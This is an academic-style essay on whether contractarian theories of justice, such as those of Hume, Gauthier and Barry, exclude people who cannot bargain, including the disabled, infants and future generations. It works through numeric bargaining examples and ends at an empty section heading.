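Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us, however badly we provoked them. He thinks we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards them. They could own nothing, because they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. He reasons that rules of property are useful because they prevent trouble, and these creatures could never cause us any.

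Hume thinks the "laws of humanity" would still bind us to use these creatures gently, but this gives them less than justice would. If a man takes dinner from one of them and it goes hungry, he has been unkind, but the creature did not own the dinner and has no right to demand it back. Hume says that our compassion and kindness would be the only check on our power, so nothing would restrain a man who felt neither.

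C produces nothing, but these creatures might be very useful, since Hume describes the relationship as command on one side and servile obedience on the other. They are outside justice because they cannot resist, which means people could order them to work rather than bargain with them.

Hume says plainly that human beings stand in this relation to animals, but he is more careful about relations between human beings. The superiority of Europeans over American Indians, he writes, "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing", and Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought they were mistaken. He also says that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance by charm and win a share of the rights. Both groups could resist to some degree, so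 neither meets Hume's condition of being incapable of all resistance. The colonial example also gives little reason to rely on the laws of humanity, since by his own account Europeans abandoned them along with justice.

Hardly any group of adults would meet such a strict condition, but newborn babies do, and so do some people with very severe disabilities. Hume also thinks the boundaries of justice can move. Rules that begin within a family spread to a whole society, and then to several societies, as people find that dealing with outsiders benefits them. He describes only expansion, but he also says the rules lose their force wherever they become useless, so the boundaries could presumably shrink as well.

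### The exclusion argument

In contractarian terms, the argument for exclusion runs as follows:

1. A rule of justice binds a person only if that person gains by being someone who keeps it.
2. A person gains by keeping rules towards somebody only if that somebody can add to the person's gains or impose costs on them.
3. Some people can do neither.
4. Therefore nobody has a duty of justice to those people.

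The theory is contractarian because, under it, rules bind only those who gain by keeping them. Margaret Moore points out that if Gauthier can show that moral rules further our interests, he can easily explain why they have authority over us. But this explanation fails wherever the rules do not further our interests.

The next premise applies the same test to each relationship. Koons notes that Gauthier's argument requires everyone to be worse off under universal injustice than under universal justice. A and B meet this condition with respect to each other, since each gets 30 by cooperating and 10 alone. They do not meet it with respect to C, because each would have 27.5 if justice required them to give C a total of 5, but 30 if they gave C nothing.

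In *Contractarianism and cooperation*, Stark (2009) explains why people who are far stronger than others have no use for rules of justice. The rules would probably stop the strong from exploiting or excluding weaker people, and would give the strong nothing in return, because they are already safe. She also gives an example of ordinary bargaining weakness. Marty and Mary will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it. Marty is desperate and Mary does not much care whether she gets anything, so she can hold out for $75 and leave him $25. Marty still gets something because Mary needs his agreement. If she could collect the $100 without him, she would have no selfish reason to offer him anything.

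The ability to harm others matters only if a person can also choose not to harm them. A bear can maul A, but A gains nothing by promising to respect the bear, because it will not spare him in return, so he would do better to build a fence. The German contractarian Peter Stemmer therefore lists three conditions for belonging to the moral community: interests, power and reason. Reason includes the ability to control one's behaviour and comply with rules. Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, argues that power is the condition that matters, since anyone who cannot control their own behaviour has nothing reliable to offer. He also thinks that Stemmer sometimes demands too much reasoning. A horse that behaves better towards people who feed it gives its owner a reason to go on feeding it, even though it has no concept of a moral rule.

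Some people can neither help nor harm others. Contractarians who want to include them therefore usually dispute the premise that the bargainers have no reason to do so, for instance by pointing out that some bargainers may care about them.

### Why imagined consent does not help

Gauthier's contract is hypothetical, so we can ask what a baby would agree to if it could speak for itself. Eggers shows that being unable to sign a contract is therefore not the reason contractarians exclude babies, animals and people in comas. It may be hard to work out what they would agree to, but Eggers points out that other moral theories also have to form some idea of what such beings want.

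C might be an articulate adult who would gladly sign, but C would still lack the agreement of A and B. If C had the ideally rational representative whom Gauthier imagines for every bargainer, that representative could make a perfect case that C needs 5, but could not offer A and B anything in return.

We could also imagine that C were able to work. A and B would then have a reason to bargain with this imaginary C, but not with the actual C, who would still add nothing to the total.

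Rawls's contract is hypothetical too, but the veil of ignorance makes it look much kinder to C. Stark concludes that rough equality of ability, which is essential to a bargaining theory like Gauthier's, does no work in Rawls's, because nobody behind the veil knows how talented they are. (Rawls later assumed that all citizens can cooperate fully. Stark defends this as a way of treating justice for everyone else separately, while Nussbaum (2003) argues that his theory cannot satisfactorily solve the problems he left open.)

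### The people contractarians exclude

Gauthier accepts the conclusion of the exclusion argument. He writes that animals, the unborn and people born "handicapped and defective" "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality" (*Morals by agreement*, p. 268, quoted in Eggers). He says little about who else might be excluded, and Eggers thinks he assumes that children can be included somehow.

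Stemmer discusses the matter at much greater length and reaches similar conclusions. On his view, morality does not protect animals, seriously disabled people or future generations, and it protects children only to a certain degree. Everyone has an interest in having a next generation to take over from the present one. That interest supports some rules about how to treat children, but Stemmer does not think it supports a general ban on hurting or killing them.

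Hobbes left it to the sovereign to decide whether a child born with severe deformities counted as a human being. He also thought that a mother was naturally free to feed her newborn or abandon it. A sovereign would have good reason to protect most children, because the state needs future citizens, but Eggers finds nothing in Hobbes that obliges the sovereign to protect all of them. As for animals, Hobbes admitted that a lion or a bear may be stronger than one man, but thought that men in alliance were stronger than any beast.

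Gauthier also applies his theory to relations between peoples at different levels of development. The difficulty is that a people with muskets may gain more by taking the land of a people with spears than by trading with them. Gauthier accepts in his opening chapter that the stronger of two unequal parties may benefit most by coercing the weaker, and that his theory would then give it no reason to refrain. He thinks we can still condemn the coercion, but that we cannot base the condemnation on a morality that rests on reason unless both sides stand to benefit from cooperating.

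This exclusion is less stable than the exclusion of someone with a lifelong disability. The people with spears may get muskets, find allies or have something to sell that cannot be taken by force. If they do, the stronger people acquire a duty of justice toward them, although nobody's need or capacity to suffer has changed.

### Contributing less than one needs

Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, points out that most people whom philosophers call vulnerable contribute something, but less than they need to survive. A and B therefore care about a person's net contribution, which is what the person adds to the total minus what they take from it.

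Suppose that E can produce nothing alone but can raise A and B's total output from 60 to 65 by working with them. E needs 8 to survive, which leaves A and B with 57, 3 less than they had without E. They would do better to leave E out, even if E works harder than either of them.

They could also offer E less than 8. Under Gauthier's rule E could claim at most the 5 that E adds. Equal relative concessions would then give E about 2.4, and A and B about 31.3 each. All three would gain by this calculation, but E cannot live on 2.4 and so would not survive to do the work. No share would both keep E alive and leave A and B better off. The bargain would work only if somebody else, such as E's family, supplied the missing 5.6.

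Gauthier recognised this problem in a footnote to *Morals by agreement*. He saw the difficulty in caring for handicapped people who need services worth more than anything they could produce, and called it an issue that nobody wants to face. He was not worried about the elderly, because they had earned their benefits by working earlier in life.

His remark about the elderly shows that a person's net contribution depends on the period one counts. A retired carpenter consumes more than he produces this year, but may have produced far more than he consumed over his life. Net contribution also depends on the surroundings. A person who uses a wheelchair might be a net contributor in an office with a lift but not on a hill farm. The same person can therefore gain or lose a claim of justice when the available work changes.

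Eriksson cites Robert Goodin's observation that many foreigners contribute to a country's wealth through chains of production, while small children and people with severe disabilities living there may contribute nothing. If a government appealed to mutual advantage to justify putting its own citizens first, it would therefore owe something to many foreigners and nothing to some of its citizens.

### Being unproductive and being harmless

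People can also contribute by holding back. Eriksson describes two musicians who each need quiet to practise, and each contributes by staying silent while the other plays. People contribute to one another's safety in the same way by refraining from theft and murder. But someone who could not rob or kill anybody has no such restraint to offer, so others have no selfish reason to show restraint in return.

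Being unproductive and being harmless therefore have different consequences. A man who cannot work but could burn down a barn still gives his neighbours a reason to make peace with him. C is harmless as well as unproductive, so A and B have no reason to share with C or to make peace.

A Hobbesian might think that a dangerous person could demand more than peace. Suppose E, if left hungry, would do damage worth 4 to A and B's stores. Feeding E would leave them only 3 worse off, so they would do better to feed E. But Gauthier could not base a fair claim on this threat, because his proviso excludes gains that people make by worsening others' situation. The proviso would stop A from profiting by raiding B, but it would also take away E's only bargaining power.

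### Three meanings of "outside justice"

Saying that C is outside justice might mean only that C has no claim to a share of what A and B produce. It might also mean that C has no claim to protection, so A and B would commit no injustice if they attacked, robbed or enslaved C. Or it might mean that C has no moral standing at all, so C's suffering would not matter morally.

The exclusion argument applies most clearly to giving C a share, since A and B would give something up and get nothing in return. The same reasoning applies to protection. If C owns something A wants, or lives where A would like to build, then A gives something up by leaving C alone, and C can offer nothing in return. Stark therefore takes bargaining contractarianism to imply that the vulnerable have no claims of justice against people who might harm them.

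She adds that, for contractarians, conduct is neither just nor unjust without agreed principles. C therefore has no duties of justice either, and would commit no injustice by taking food from A's store, though this freedom is of little use to someone who cannot exercise it. Hobbes similarly gave animals a natural right to all things, but Eggers explains that this was only a liberty. It placed people under no obligation, and they were equally free to kill or subdue the animals.

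The argument does not show that C has no moral standing, unless self-interested agreement is the only source of morality. Hume thought that the laws of humanity would apply even where justice did not. Eriksson reports that Sugden similarly thinks we have duties to help vulnerable people, but that these are not duties of justice.

Gauthier can't say this as easily, because he treats moral principles in general as principles of rational choice. The phrase "a morality tied to mutuality" may leave room for a morality that is not tied to it, but he would need to explain why that morality has authority over a self-interested person. On his theory, A may feed C out of affection, but would have no duty to continue if that affection faded. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, thinks that Gauthier concedes too much, and that contractarians can justify equal standing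 for human persons in some respects and decent treatment for many animals.

### Does the Lockean proviso protect C?

If Gauthier's proviso applies to everyone, it protects C from attack. Suppose A takes C's coat. C is colder than if A had never existed, and A is warmer, so A has broken the proviso. Forcing C to work would break it too. But C would still have no claim to a share, and A could let C starve, because C would also have starved if A had never existed.

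On a narrower reading, the proviso binds A only towards people with whom A hopes to cooperate, so it does nothing for C.

Interpreters disagree about which reading is right, although they do not always discuss the proviso. Lehning calls it an impartial moral requirement, which suggests that it covers everyone, but he also says that the prospect of mutual advantage brings rights into play. Eggers groups Gauthier with Hobbes and Stemmer, and takes all three to deny fundamental moral rights to disabled people and animals. He also quotes Hampton, who says that Hobbesian moral theory gives us no reason to respect people we do not need as partners or are strong enough to dominate. Her examples include old people and the handicapped.

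The wider reading fits the wording of the proviso, which refers to worsening the situation "of another" without requiring the other to be a possible partner. The narrower reading fits Gauthier's reasons better. He calls justice the virtue "appropriate to co-operation", and he accepts that a stronger party may have no reason to refrain from coercion. His argument that victims will not keep coerced bargains gives A a good reason not to coerce B, whose willing cooperation A needs. But A does not need C to keep any agreement, so C's resentment does not harm A.

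A contractarian who wants the proviso to protect C therefore has to find some advantage that A gets by obeying it, and the advantage cannot come from C. It might come from B, if B refused to deal with anyone who robbed helpless people. But C would then be safe only as long as B objected and A needed B.

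## Barry's objection: justice should protect those who cannot bargain

Gauthier accepted that his theory excludes people like C. The political philosopher Brian Barry saw this exclusion as one of several reasons to reject justice as mutual advantage altogether. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), he contrasts accounts that trace justice to the advantage everyone gets from limits on self-interest with accounts that connect it to impartiality. He defends impartiality there and in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). Nielsen quotes him as defining justice as what rational people would agree to "under conditions that do not allow for bargaining power to be translated into advantage".

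Barry makes three separate arguments against mutual advantage. The first is that a rule can benefit everyone and still be unjust. The second is that rules based on mutual advantage lose their support when power shifts. The third is that these rules leave out people with no bargaining power. A contractarian could answer any one of these arguments and still have to answer the other two.

### Unjust deals that benefit both sides

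In *Theories of Justice*, Barry gives the example of two "noxious neighbours" who reach an agreement that leaves both better off. But the agreement rests on fear and vulnerability, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128* explains. An earlier column, *Mind the Economy/ Justice 127*, compares the neighbours to delivery riders who take badly paid jobs because they would otherwise earn nothing.

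The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had worked out a more exact case in 1955, which Rawls retells in a footnote. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet, and each can hear the other. Luke prefers silence to both of them playing at once, while Matthew prefers the reverse. Matthew can therefore threaten to play every night, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Both men do better than they would with constant noise, but Matthew gets more evenings only because he minds the noise less.

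Nielsen adds harsher cases. A person facing starvation may gain by accepting subsistence wages, and a very poor family may gain by sending its children to work in bad conditions. Someone desperate enough might even gain by selling himself into slavery. If mutual benefit were enough to make terms just, all of these arrangements could be just.

A contractarian might reply that such hard bargains never really benefit the strong, because the weak will not stick to them. Nielsen calls this a chancy empirical claim, since a powerful group can stay secure for a long time. The reply also makes the injustice of slavery depend on whether slaves are likely to rebel.

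Gauthier has a better answer because his theory keeps some kinds of bargaining power from affecting the terms. The proviso excludes gains from threats, and equal relative concessions give B 30 of the 60 even if B is too hungry to hold out for long. Barry's argument about content is therefore much more damaging to a contractarian who accepts whatever terms the parties' actual strength produces than to Gauthier.

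But Gauthier's fairer terms are harder to justify to A, who might get 45 from a hungry B. In *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, a review of the debate over Barry's second book, Cross (2001) sets out three questions that Barry asks of any theory of justice: what the motive is for behaving justly, what makes a set of rules just, and how the two answers fit together. Barry thinks a theory is internally inconsistent if it can't answer the last question. If the motive is self-interest, a rule that ignores bargaining power gives the stronger party a reason to break it.

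### When power shifts

Suppose two neighbours share a pasture that yields 110 a year. If they fight over it, they destroy 44 and the winner takes the other 66. Each neighbour's chance of winning is proportional to his strength. If they agree not to fight, they save the 44 and divide it equally.

| Relative strength | What each can expect from fighting | What each gets by agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
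| 1 to 1 | 33 and 33 | 55 and 55 |
| 10 to 1 | 60 and 6 | 82 and 28 |

When the neighbours are equally strong, each gets 55 and neither has any reason to fight. Then one becomes ten times as strong as the other. He can now expect 60 from fighting, which is more than the old agreement gives him, so he demands new terms. The weaker neighbour accepts 28 because he could expect only 6 if he refused. The pasture yields as much as before, and the weaker man works as hard and needs as much as before.

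Both agreements are mutually advantageous when the neighbours make them. But the equal division was a truce that lasted only as long as the balance of strength behind it. If the stronger man could evict his neighbour without loss or risk, he could take all 110, and no agreement could give him more. The weaker man would then be in C's position.

According to Cross, Barry also thinks that self-interested people will cheat on agreements even when the balance of power stays the same. Gauthier replied in *Impartiality, Neutrality and Justice* (1998), a collection of essays on Barry's book, with a simpler version of his case for constrained maximization. He argued that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy.

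This reply works better against secret cheating than against a change in power. The stronger neighbour isn't deceiving anyone, since he openly asks for new terms. He gives up 27 a year by keeping the old terms, so he has reason to keep them only if a reputation for keeping agreements is worth at least that much to him. It might be if he trades with many people who would hear about it, but probably not if the weaker neighbour is the only person who would mind.

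Critics have also questioned how much Barry's appeal to instability proves. Jonathan Wolff, in the same collection, points out that breaches threaten a society only if they are widespread and accumulate, and whether they do is a question of fact. Cross agrees that the facts could go either way, and finds this a strange basis for deciding what justice is. Horton (1996), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial*, notes that many people will violate any principles of justice if they stand to gain enough. Barry therefore can't defeat mutual advantage just by showing that its rules might break down, because his own might too.

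Barry's argument is more convincing as a point about what the stronger neighbour may justly do. Under justice as impartiality, he would act unjustly by demanding 82, whether or not anyone could stop him. A mutual-advantage theorist who lets the terms depend on relative strength can't say this, because the old terms stopped being advantageous to the neighbour when he became stronger. Gauthier can say that the demand relies on a threat, which the proviso forbids, but he then needs to show that the stronger man gains by respecting the proviso.

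### People with no bargaining power

Barry argues that a theory of justice is inadequate if it denies justice to people who can't contribute. This argument about scope is often called the vulnerability objection. Nielsen adds that mutual advantage would let others treat such people, including young children and future generations, merely as means, and quotes Hobbes's remark that irresistible power "justifieth all actions really and properly in whomsoever it is found".

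According to Nielsen, Barry, Will Kymlicka and Allen Buchanan all conclude that mutual advantage isn't a theory of justice, because it doesn't give equal weight to everyone's interests. By 1995 Barry was willing to call it a "kind of justice", since it does limit behaviour. Cross regards this concession as purely verbal, like agreeing that a child's plastic hammer is a hammer.

Cross thinks the key to Barry's view is that Barry expects justice to overcome self-interest. A and B already have selfish reasons to treat each other tolerably. Nothing in A's self-interest protects C, who can neither contribute nor resist, so C has the most to gain from a rule of justice, but a mutual-advantage theory gives him no such rule.

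Gauthier could fairly answer that his theory does restrain self-interest, because a constrained maximizer passes up gains that she could make by cheating. But it doesn't ask anyone to accept an overall loss. Barry's objection is therefore better if it rests on a judgement about cases rather than a claim about what the word "justice" must mean. Someone who robs a helpless man, or leaves him to starve beside a full store of food, wrongs him. Most people are more confident of that than of any theory of rational bargaining.

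### Why reciprocity also leaves C out

In *Theories of Justice*, Barry discussed two kinds of theory. Allan Gibbard objected in 1991 that Barry had missed a possibility between them, which Gibbard attributed to Rawls. *Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister 2010) describes this possibility as a person's commitment, on principle, to treating well those who treat her well. She keeps this commitment even when it no longer benefits her, so she is not an egoist, but she also doesn't give equal weight to everyone's interests.

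Barry compares three views in *Justice as Impartiality*. Wolff (1996) calls them "rational", "fair", and "reasonable" in his paper of that title.

| View | Why people keep the rules | What makes the rules just | C's claim to a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual advantage ("rational") | Each gains by it | Everyone does better than without agreement | None |
| Reciprocity ("fair") | They want to return benefits fairly | Contributors get a fair return | None |
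| Impartiality ("reasonable") | They want rules that others could also accept | Nobody could reasonably reject them | As good as anyone's |

Reciprocity avoids the trouble over the pasture. A man who values fair returns will go on dividing the pasture equally after he becomes stronger, because his neighbour is still keeping the agreement.

Barry has two objections to reciprocity. According to Cross, he thinks it combines a motive to act fairly with terms that mutual advantage supplies. Those terms can be unfair, and then a desire to be fair gives nobody a reason to keep them. A supporter of reciprocity can avoid this objection by measuring benefits from a fair starting point. Barry's second objection still applies, because even this version is about returning like for like. In a passage that Lister quotes, Barry writes that it "allows for the exclusion of those who cannot provide benefits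 for others". C has given A and B nothing, so they have nothing to return.

Lister thinks this follows only if reciprocity means an exchange of benefits. On his view, the point of sharing fairly is to establish a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals. Someone who could contribute but refuses is failing to recognise the others as equals. A severely disabled person who can't contribute isn't failing in this way, so we still have duties to him. Those duties depend only on reasonable assurance that people who can reciprocate will.

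Lister's account of reciprocity is attractive, and it gives C a claim. But C has that claim because C is an equal, so Lister has already accepted the main assumption of justice as impartiality. His account also fits a disabled adult better than a newborn baby, who can't recognise anyone as an equal but doesn't refuse to either.

### Barry's complaint about Rawls

Barry thinks Rawls tried to combine impartiality with mutual advantage, and that the two don't fit together. In *Reasonable Agreement*, a doctoral thesis Barry supervised, Bufacchi (1994) calls the result a "forced marriage" of the Hobbesian and Kantian traditions.

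Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, each person has a strong reason to choose principles that provide for C, since each might turn out to be C. But Rawls also adopted Hume's circumstances of justice, which include rough equality of powers, and C is much less powerful than A and B. If justice arises only between rough equals, the people behind the veil never have to consider C. Strength would then determine whom Rawls's principles protect, even though he designed them to ignore it.

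Horton explains that Barry calls the conditions that tend to produce just outcomes the "circumstances of impartiality", which include equal power and full information. People who bargain under those conditions should agree to something close to what justice requires. Barry is suspicious of agreements made where power is unequal, whereas Hume thought that justice had no place once the inequality was great enough.

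Lister describes several defences of Rawls. Samuel Freeman points out that citizens who use Rawls's imagined parties to think about justice aren't motivated by the parties' self-interest, and that Rawls always measured mutual benefit from a fair baseline. Rawls wrote in 1963 that we owe justice to those who are capable of a sense of justice, and a helpless adult may have that capacity. He later said that the capacity was sufficient but not necessary for being owed justice. Lister replies that Rawls also made each person's willingness to contribute depend on whether others contribute, so the problem of non-contributors returns.

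Barry is right that the two parts of Rawls's theory conflict, but this may be easy to resolve. Stark argued that Rawls's theory doesn't need the assumption of rough equality, so Rawls could have dropped it from the circumstances of justice and kept the veil. He would still have had to explain what his principles imply for people who can't cooperate fully, since he wrote them for people who can.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

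Barry takes his own test from Scanlon, who proposed it for morality in general, but Barry uses it only for justice. He imagines people who must agree on the rules of their society and know their own talents, circumstances and aims. He rejects the veil of ignorance because, as Cross reports, he thinks people who don't know these things can't really agree with one another. The people he imagines want to advance their own aims, but also to find principles that others with the same wish could accept. A rule is just if none of them could reasonably reject it.

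According to Cross, the test assumes that all human beings are morally equal, that anyone who defends an inequality must be able to justify it to the people who get least, and that pointing out how well others do under a policy does not adequately justify it to those who do badly. A rule that enriches 95% of people at the expense of the other 5% can therefore fail the test, however large the total gain.

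Suppose A proposes that A and B keep 30 each and C gets nothing, and C objects that he will starve. If A and B each gave him 2.5, they would still have 27.5 each. Their complaint about losing 2.5 is much weaker than C's complaint about starving, so C can reasonably reject A's proposal, and A and B can't reasonably reject the alternative. C has no reason to accept A's proposal just because he offers nothing in return and couldn't do anything if A refused him, though these facts explain how A could get away with giving him nothing.

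The test is less clear about whether C should get more than 5. C might propose 20 each, arguing that all three are equals. A and B might reject this because they do all the work. They would have to justify the inequality to C, but Barry's assumptions don't settle how much their work should count.

According to Cross, Richard Arneson objects that the test only tells people to follow the moral rules best supported by moral reasons. Cross replies that Barry's assumptions narrow the question considerably, because nobody may reject a rule merely for failing to favour their own idea of a good life. This restriction helps more with disputes about religion than with disputes about how much a worker may keep. Still, a test can establish that zero is too little for C even if it doesn't settle the exact size of C's share.

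C might also be a newborn. Kymlicka, whom Horton quotes, asks what it means to seek agreement with infants, or to justify one's actions to people who don't exist yet. He worries that Barry's emphasis on agreement leaves out people who most need protection, much as an emphasis on bargaining power does.

Barry can answer that someone else may speak for the baby. A representative in Gauthier's bargain needs something to offer, which C's representative lacked, but in Barry's test a good reason is enough, and a baby's need for food is a good reason whoever states it. But then the imagined agreement isn't essential. Barry (1996), in *Contractual Justice*, asks whether the contract is necessary or merely useful, and Cross reads him as treating it as an aid to clear thinking, so that we could reach the same conclusions without it. Horton similarly concludes that agreement adds little to the theory.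 The baby's protection comes from the assumption that its interests count equally.

### Does the test assume what it should prove?

A contractarian can reply that Barry's test protects C because he assumed equality from the start. Matt Matravers makes this objection in the 1998 collection, arguing that justice as impartiality can compete with mutual advantage only if people are already substantially committed to human equality. Barry largely agrees. Cross reports that Barry acknowledges the theory is about what follows if one accepts fundamental equality. Horton quotes him as "not in the least embarrassed" to have introduced moral ideas into his account of reasonable rejection.

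Unlike Gauthier, Barry did not try to give the sceptic a reason to be moral. He thought it absurd to demand that a theory "pick people up by the scruff of the neck" and force them to behave justly whatever they believe. If A doesn't care whether he can justify his conduct to C, Barry's test won't make him care. Whether enough people do care is a question about moral motivation, which Barry treated separately.

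This reply weakens the test as a proof of equality much more than it weakens the three arguments against mutual advantage. It does not affect the stability argument at all, because that argument starts from the contractarian's own assumption that people act from self-interest. The argument's weakness is that it depends on facts about power and reputation.

The content argument rests on the moral judgement that a deal can benefit a desperate person and still be unjust. But one can accept this judgement without accepting Barry's whole theory, and Gauthier accepts part of it when he excludes coerced gains. A contractarian who thinks any deal is just if both sides gain can reject the judgement, but he then has to defend the slave contract.

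The scope argument is the most open to challenge, since it relies on the claim that people with no bargaining power have claims of justice, which Gauthier denies. It can't refute a consistent egoist, but it does show that Gauthier's theory conflicts with one of the firmest judgements people make about justice. A contractarian who wants to explain ordinary morality has to count that conflict against the theory.

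### Are duties to the weak duties of justice?

A contractarian can also agree that A must not let C starve, but say that this duty has nothing to do with justice. Hume and Sugden take this position. Lister finds a similar idea in Jonathan Quong's defence of contractualism, in which a natural duty of aid protects severely disabled people, and a state may force people to do their part. Lister thinks we must save a drowning stranger if we can do so with little sacrifice, even if the stranger wouldn't do the same for us.

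This reply doesn't affect the content and stability arguments. They concern people who do bargain with each other, and a duty to rescue the starving doesn't determine how two neighbours should divide a pasture.

The reply weakens the scope argument because it removes the most shocking implication. If A has a strict duty to feed C and others may enforce it, C won't starve, whatever we call the duty. But a claim of justice might entitle C to a larger share of what A and B produce, whereas aid stops when he has enough. The duty of aid would also have to come with a duty not to rob or enslave C, which is harder to describe as charity.

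Wolff would keep a role for mutual advantage, reciprocity and impartiality, and Horton complains that Barry never seriously considered whether each might explain a limited part of justice. On this view, mutual advantage could govern trade between people of similar strength, while impartial duties protect everyone else.

Gauthier can't adopt this solution without changing his theory, because A gains nothing by feeding C. Hume could appeal to human sympathy, but sympathy better explains why A might help than why A must. Any contractarian who accepts a strict duty to C therefore needs a source of duty other than advantage, and has to explain why that source doesn't also oblige the stronger neighbour to keep dividing the pasture equally.

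## Future generations: people who can give nothing back

Someone who rejects the vulnerability objection can always question the example. C might recover, find an ally, or turn out to have a skill that A and B overlooked. People who will live two hundred years from now can do none of these things in time to affect us. We can harm them badly, for instance by ruining the soil they will farm, but they can't pay us to stop or punish us if we continue.

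According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the balance of power among living people is fairly changeable, but the imbalance between the living and their remote descendants is permanent. A people armed with spears may later get muskets, but nobody can make life harder for someone who died a century earlier. Some theorists propose trustees or a public office to represent future people. A trustee could make a good case and might delay a law, but living people appoint the trustee and can abolish the office, so future people still have nothing to withhold.

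There is a partial exception, because later generations can honour or blacken the reputations of the dead and continue or abandon their projects (Cormack 2019, *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*). This gives people a reason for restraint only if they care what happens after they die, and even someone who cares about their reputation has little to fear if later generations won't know who did the damage.

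Cormack calls justice between generations whose lives overlap the "soft" problem and justice between generations that never meet the "hard" problem. Gauthier tries to use overlap to solve the hard problem too.

### Do we owe our descendants what our ancestors gave us?

Barry argued that future generations are a problem for the whole doctrine of the circumstances of justice. His essay "Circumstances of Justice and Future Generations" appeared in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1978), which he edited with R. I. Sikora. If justice requires rough equality of power, nothing we do to remote descendants can be unjust, however much they suffer and however little we gain. Barry thinks we can treat them unjustly, so he rejects the requirement.

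A follower of Hume could answer that ruining future generations' soil would be cruel rather than unjust. But they would then have to rely on our compassion, which is usually weak towards strangers we will never meet.

In *Do Countries Have Moral Obligations?*, Barry describes reciprocity as the most universally acknowledged conception of justice, on which people should return benefits and exchange equal value for equal value. His essay "Justice as Reciprocity" (1979) examines how far this idea extends. It can't extend directly to posterity, who have given us nothing. In *Justice and Future Generations*, Hubin (1976) quotes a joke that Joseph Addison published in 1714 about our always doing something for posterity: "I would fain see Posterity do something for us."

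A common reply, which philosophers call indirect reciprocity, is that we should repay our ancestors by giving to our descendants. Gosseries (2015), in *Teorías de la justicia intergeneracional*, breaks this idea into two claims. The first is that we owe something to the next generation because we received something from the previous one. The second is that we must pass on at least as much as we inherited. He compares the idea to a mountain hut where a sign asks hikers to leave it as clean as they found it.

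Barry denies that receiving a gift creates such a debt. If a stranger hands me a toffee apple and I eat it, I don't have to hand out toffee apples to other people. It is even less clear that our ancestors' gifts put us in debt, since we never had the chance to refuse them. And if a gift did create a debt, we would expect to owe it to the giver.

Gosseries suggests that someone who takes the inheritance and passes nothing on is a free-rider, like a passenger who travels without a ticket. But a passenger without a ticket does wrong because a rule already requires passengers to pay, and Barry questions whether such a rule exists between generations.

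Gosseries raises several problems of his own. If our debt to our children is really a debt to our ancestors, we must have duties to the dead, which many people find hard to believe. The first generation inherited nothing, so the theory can't explain why it would have been wrong for that generation to squander what it had. He adds that the same problem arises for every generation, because each is the first to have whatever it invents or discovers. The theory also requires too little after a disaster. If our parents wrecked half the farmland, we have to pass on only the half they left us.

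Fritsch (2020), in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice*, defends a form of indirect reciprocity by emphasising how much each generation depends on earlier ones. This dependence is real and may explain why many people feel they ought to pass something on, but it doesn't answer the toffee-apple objection. Even if it did, it would not help Gauthier, because a self-interested person who has already inherited a fortune gains nothing by leaving one.

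### Gauthier's chain of bargains

Gauthier answers that generations overlap, so bargains between contemporaries connect people who never meet. Each of us deals with people older and younger than ourselves, and this creates "a continuous thread of interaction" from the remote past to the far future. When we agree on terms with our elders, we have to remember that we will need similar terms with people younger than us, who will need similar terms with people younger still.

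Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, illustrates the idea with a family. A woman will need her nephew to look after her in old age, and he will do it only if he has £10,000 in the bank. If her parent doesn't set that money aside for him, she will have to save for her own old age instead of looking after her parent. If paid care would cost the parent more than £10,000, the parent does better to save the money for the nephew. The nephew thus has power over the parent even if their lives never overlap.

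The example works because the nephew's poverty would harm the daughter, and the daughter's response would harm the parent. If either link were missing, the parent could safely spend the money.

### A harm that arrives late

Suppose a policy would bring generation 1 a gain of 10, generation 2 a gain of 2, and generation 5 a loss of 100. Generations 3 and 4 would neither gain nor lose. Each generation overlaps only with the ones immediately before and after it.

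| Generations alive together | Effect on the older | Effect on the younger | Who has a reason to object? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | +10 | +2 | Neither |
| 2 and 3 | Already has its 2 | 0 | Neither |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | −100 | Generation 5, but generation 1 is dead |

The policy destroys 88 more than it creates, and nobody who could have stopped it has a selfish reason to do so. The delay makes this possible, because if generation 2 bore the loss of 100, it could refuse to cooperate with generation 1 or pay it 11 to drop the policy.

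In principle, generation 5 could pay too, through the generations in between. Generation 2 pays 11 to generation 1 to drop the policy. Generation 3 then pays 14 to generation 2, which covers that payment, replaces the 2 that generation 2 would have gained from the policy, and leaves 1 over. Generation 4 pays 15 to generation 3, and generation 5 pays 16 to generation 4. Everyone is better off than under the policy, since the first four generations each gain 1 and generation 5 pays 16 instead of losing 100.

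But by the time generation 5 is asked to pay, the danger has passed. It keeps its 100 whether it pays or not, so a self-interested generation 5 won't pay. Generation 4 can foresee this and won't pay generation 3, and so on back to generation 2, which won't pay generation 1.

Constrained maximization doesn't solve this. Constrained maximizers keep agreements that they would gain by breaking, but generation 5 never agreed to anything. It would have to honour a deal that other people made before it was born, on the ground that it would have agreed if anyone could have asked. The disposition to cooperate that Gauthier describes is useful because others can detect it and respond to it, but generation 1 can't detect the dispositions of people who don't exist yet.

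The Lockean proviso, which forbids bettering one's own situation by worsening another's, is one possible basis Weikard considers for the rights of future generations. Gauthier's test compares a person's situation with what it would have been in the other party's absence. Generation 5 would not exist without generation 1, so the proviso does not directly rule out the policy under this test. If we instead compared generation 5's soil with soil that generation 1 never touched, the policy would break the proviso, but generation 1 would still need a self-interested reason to obey it.

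### Could later generations punish earlier ones?

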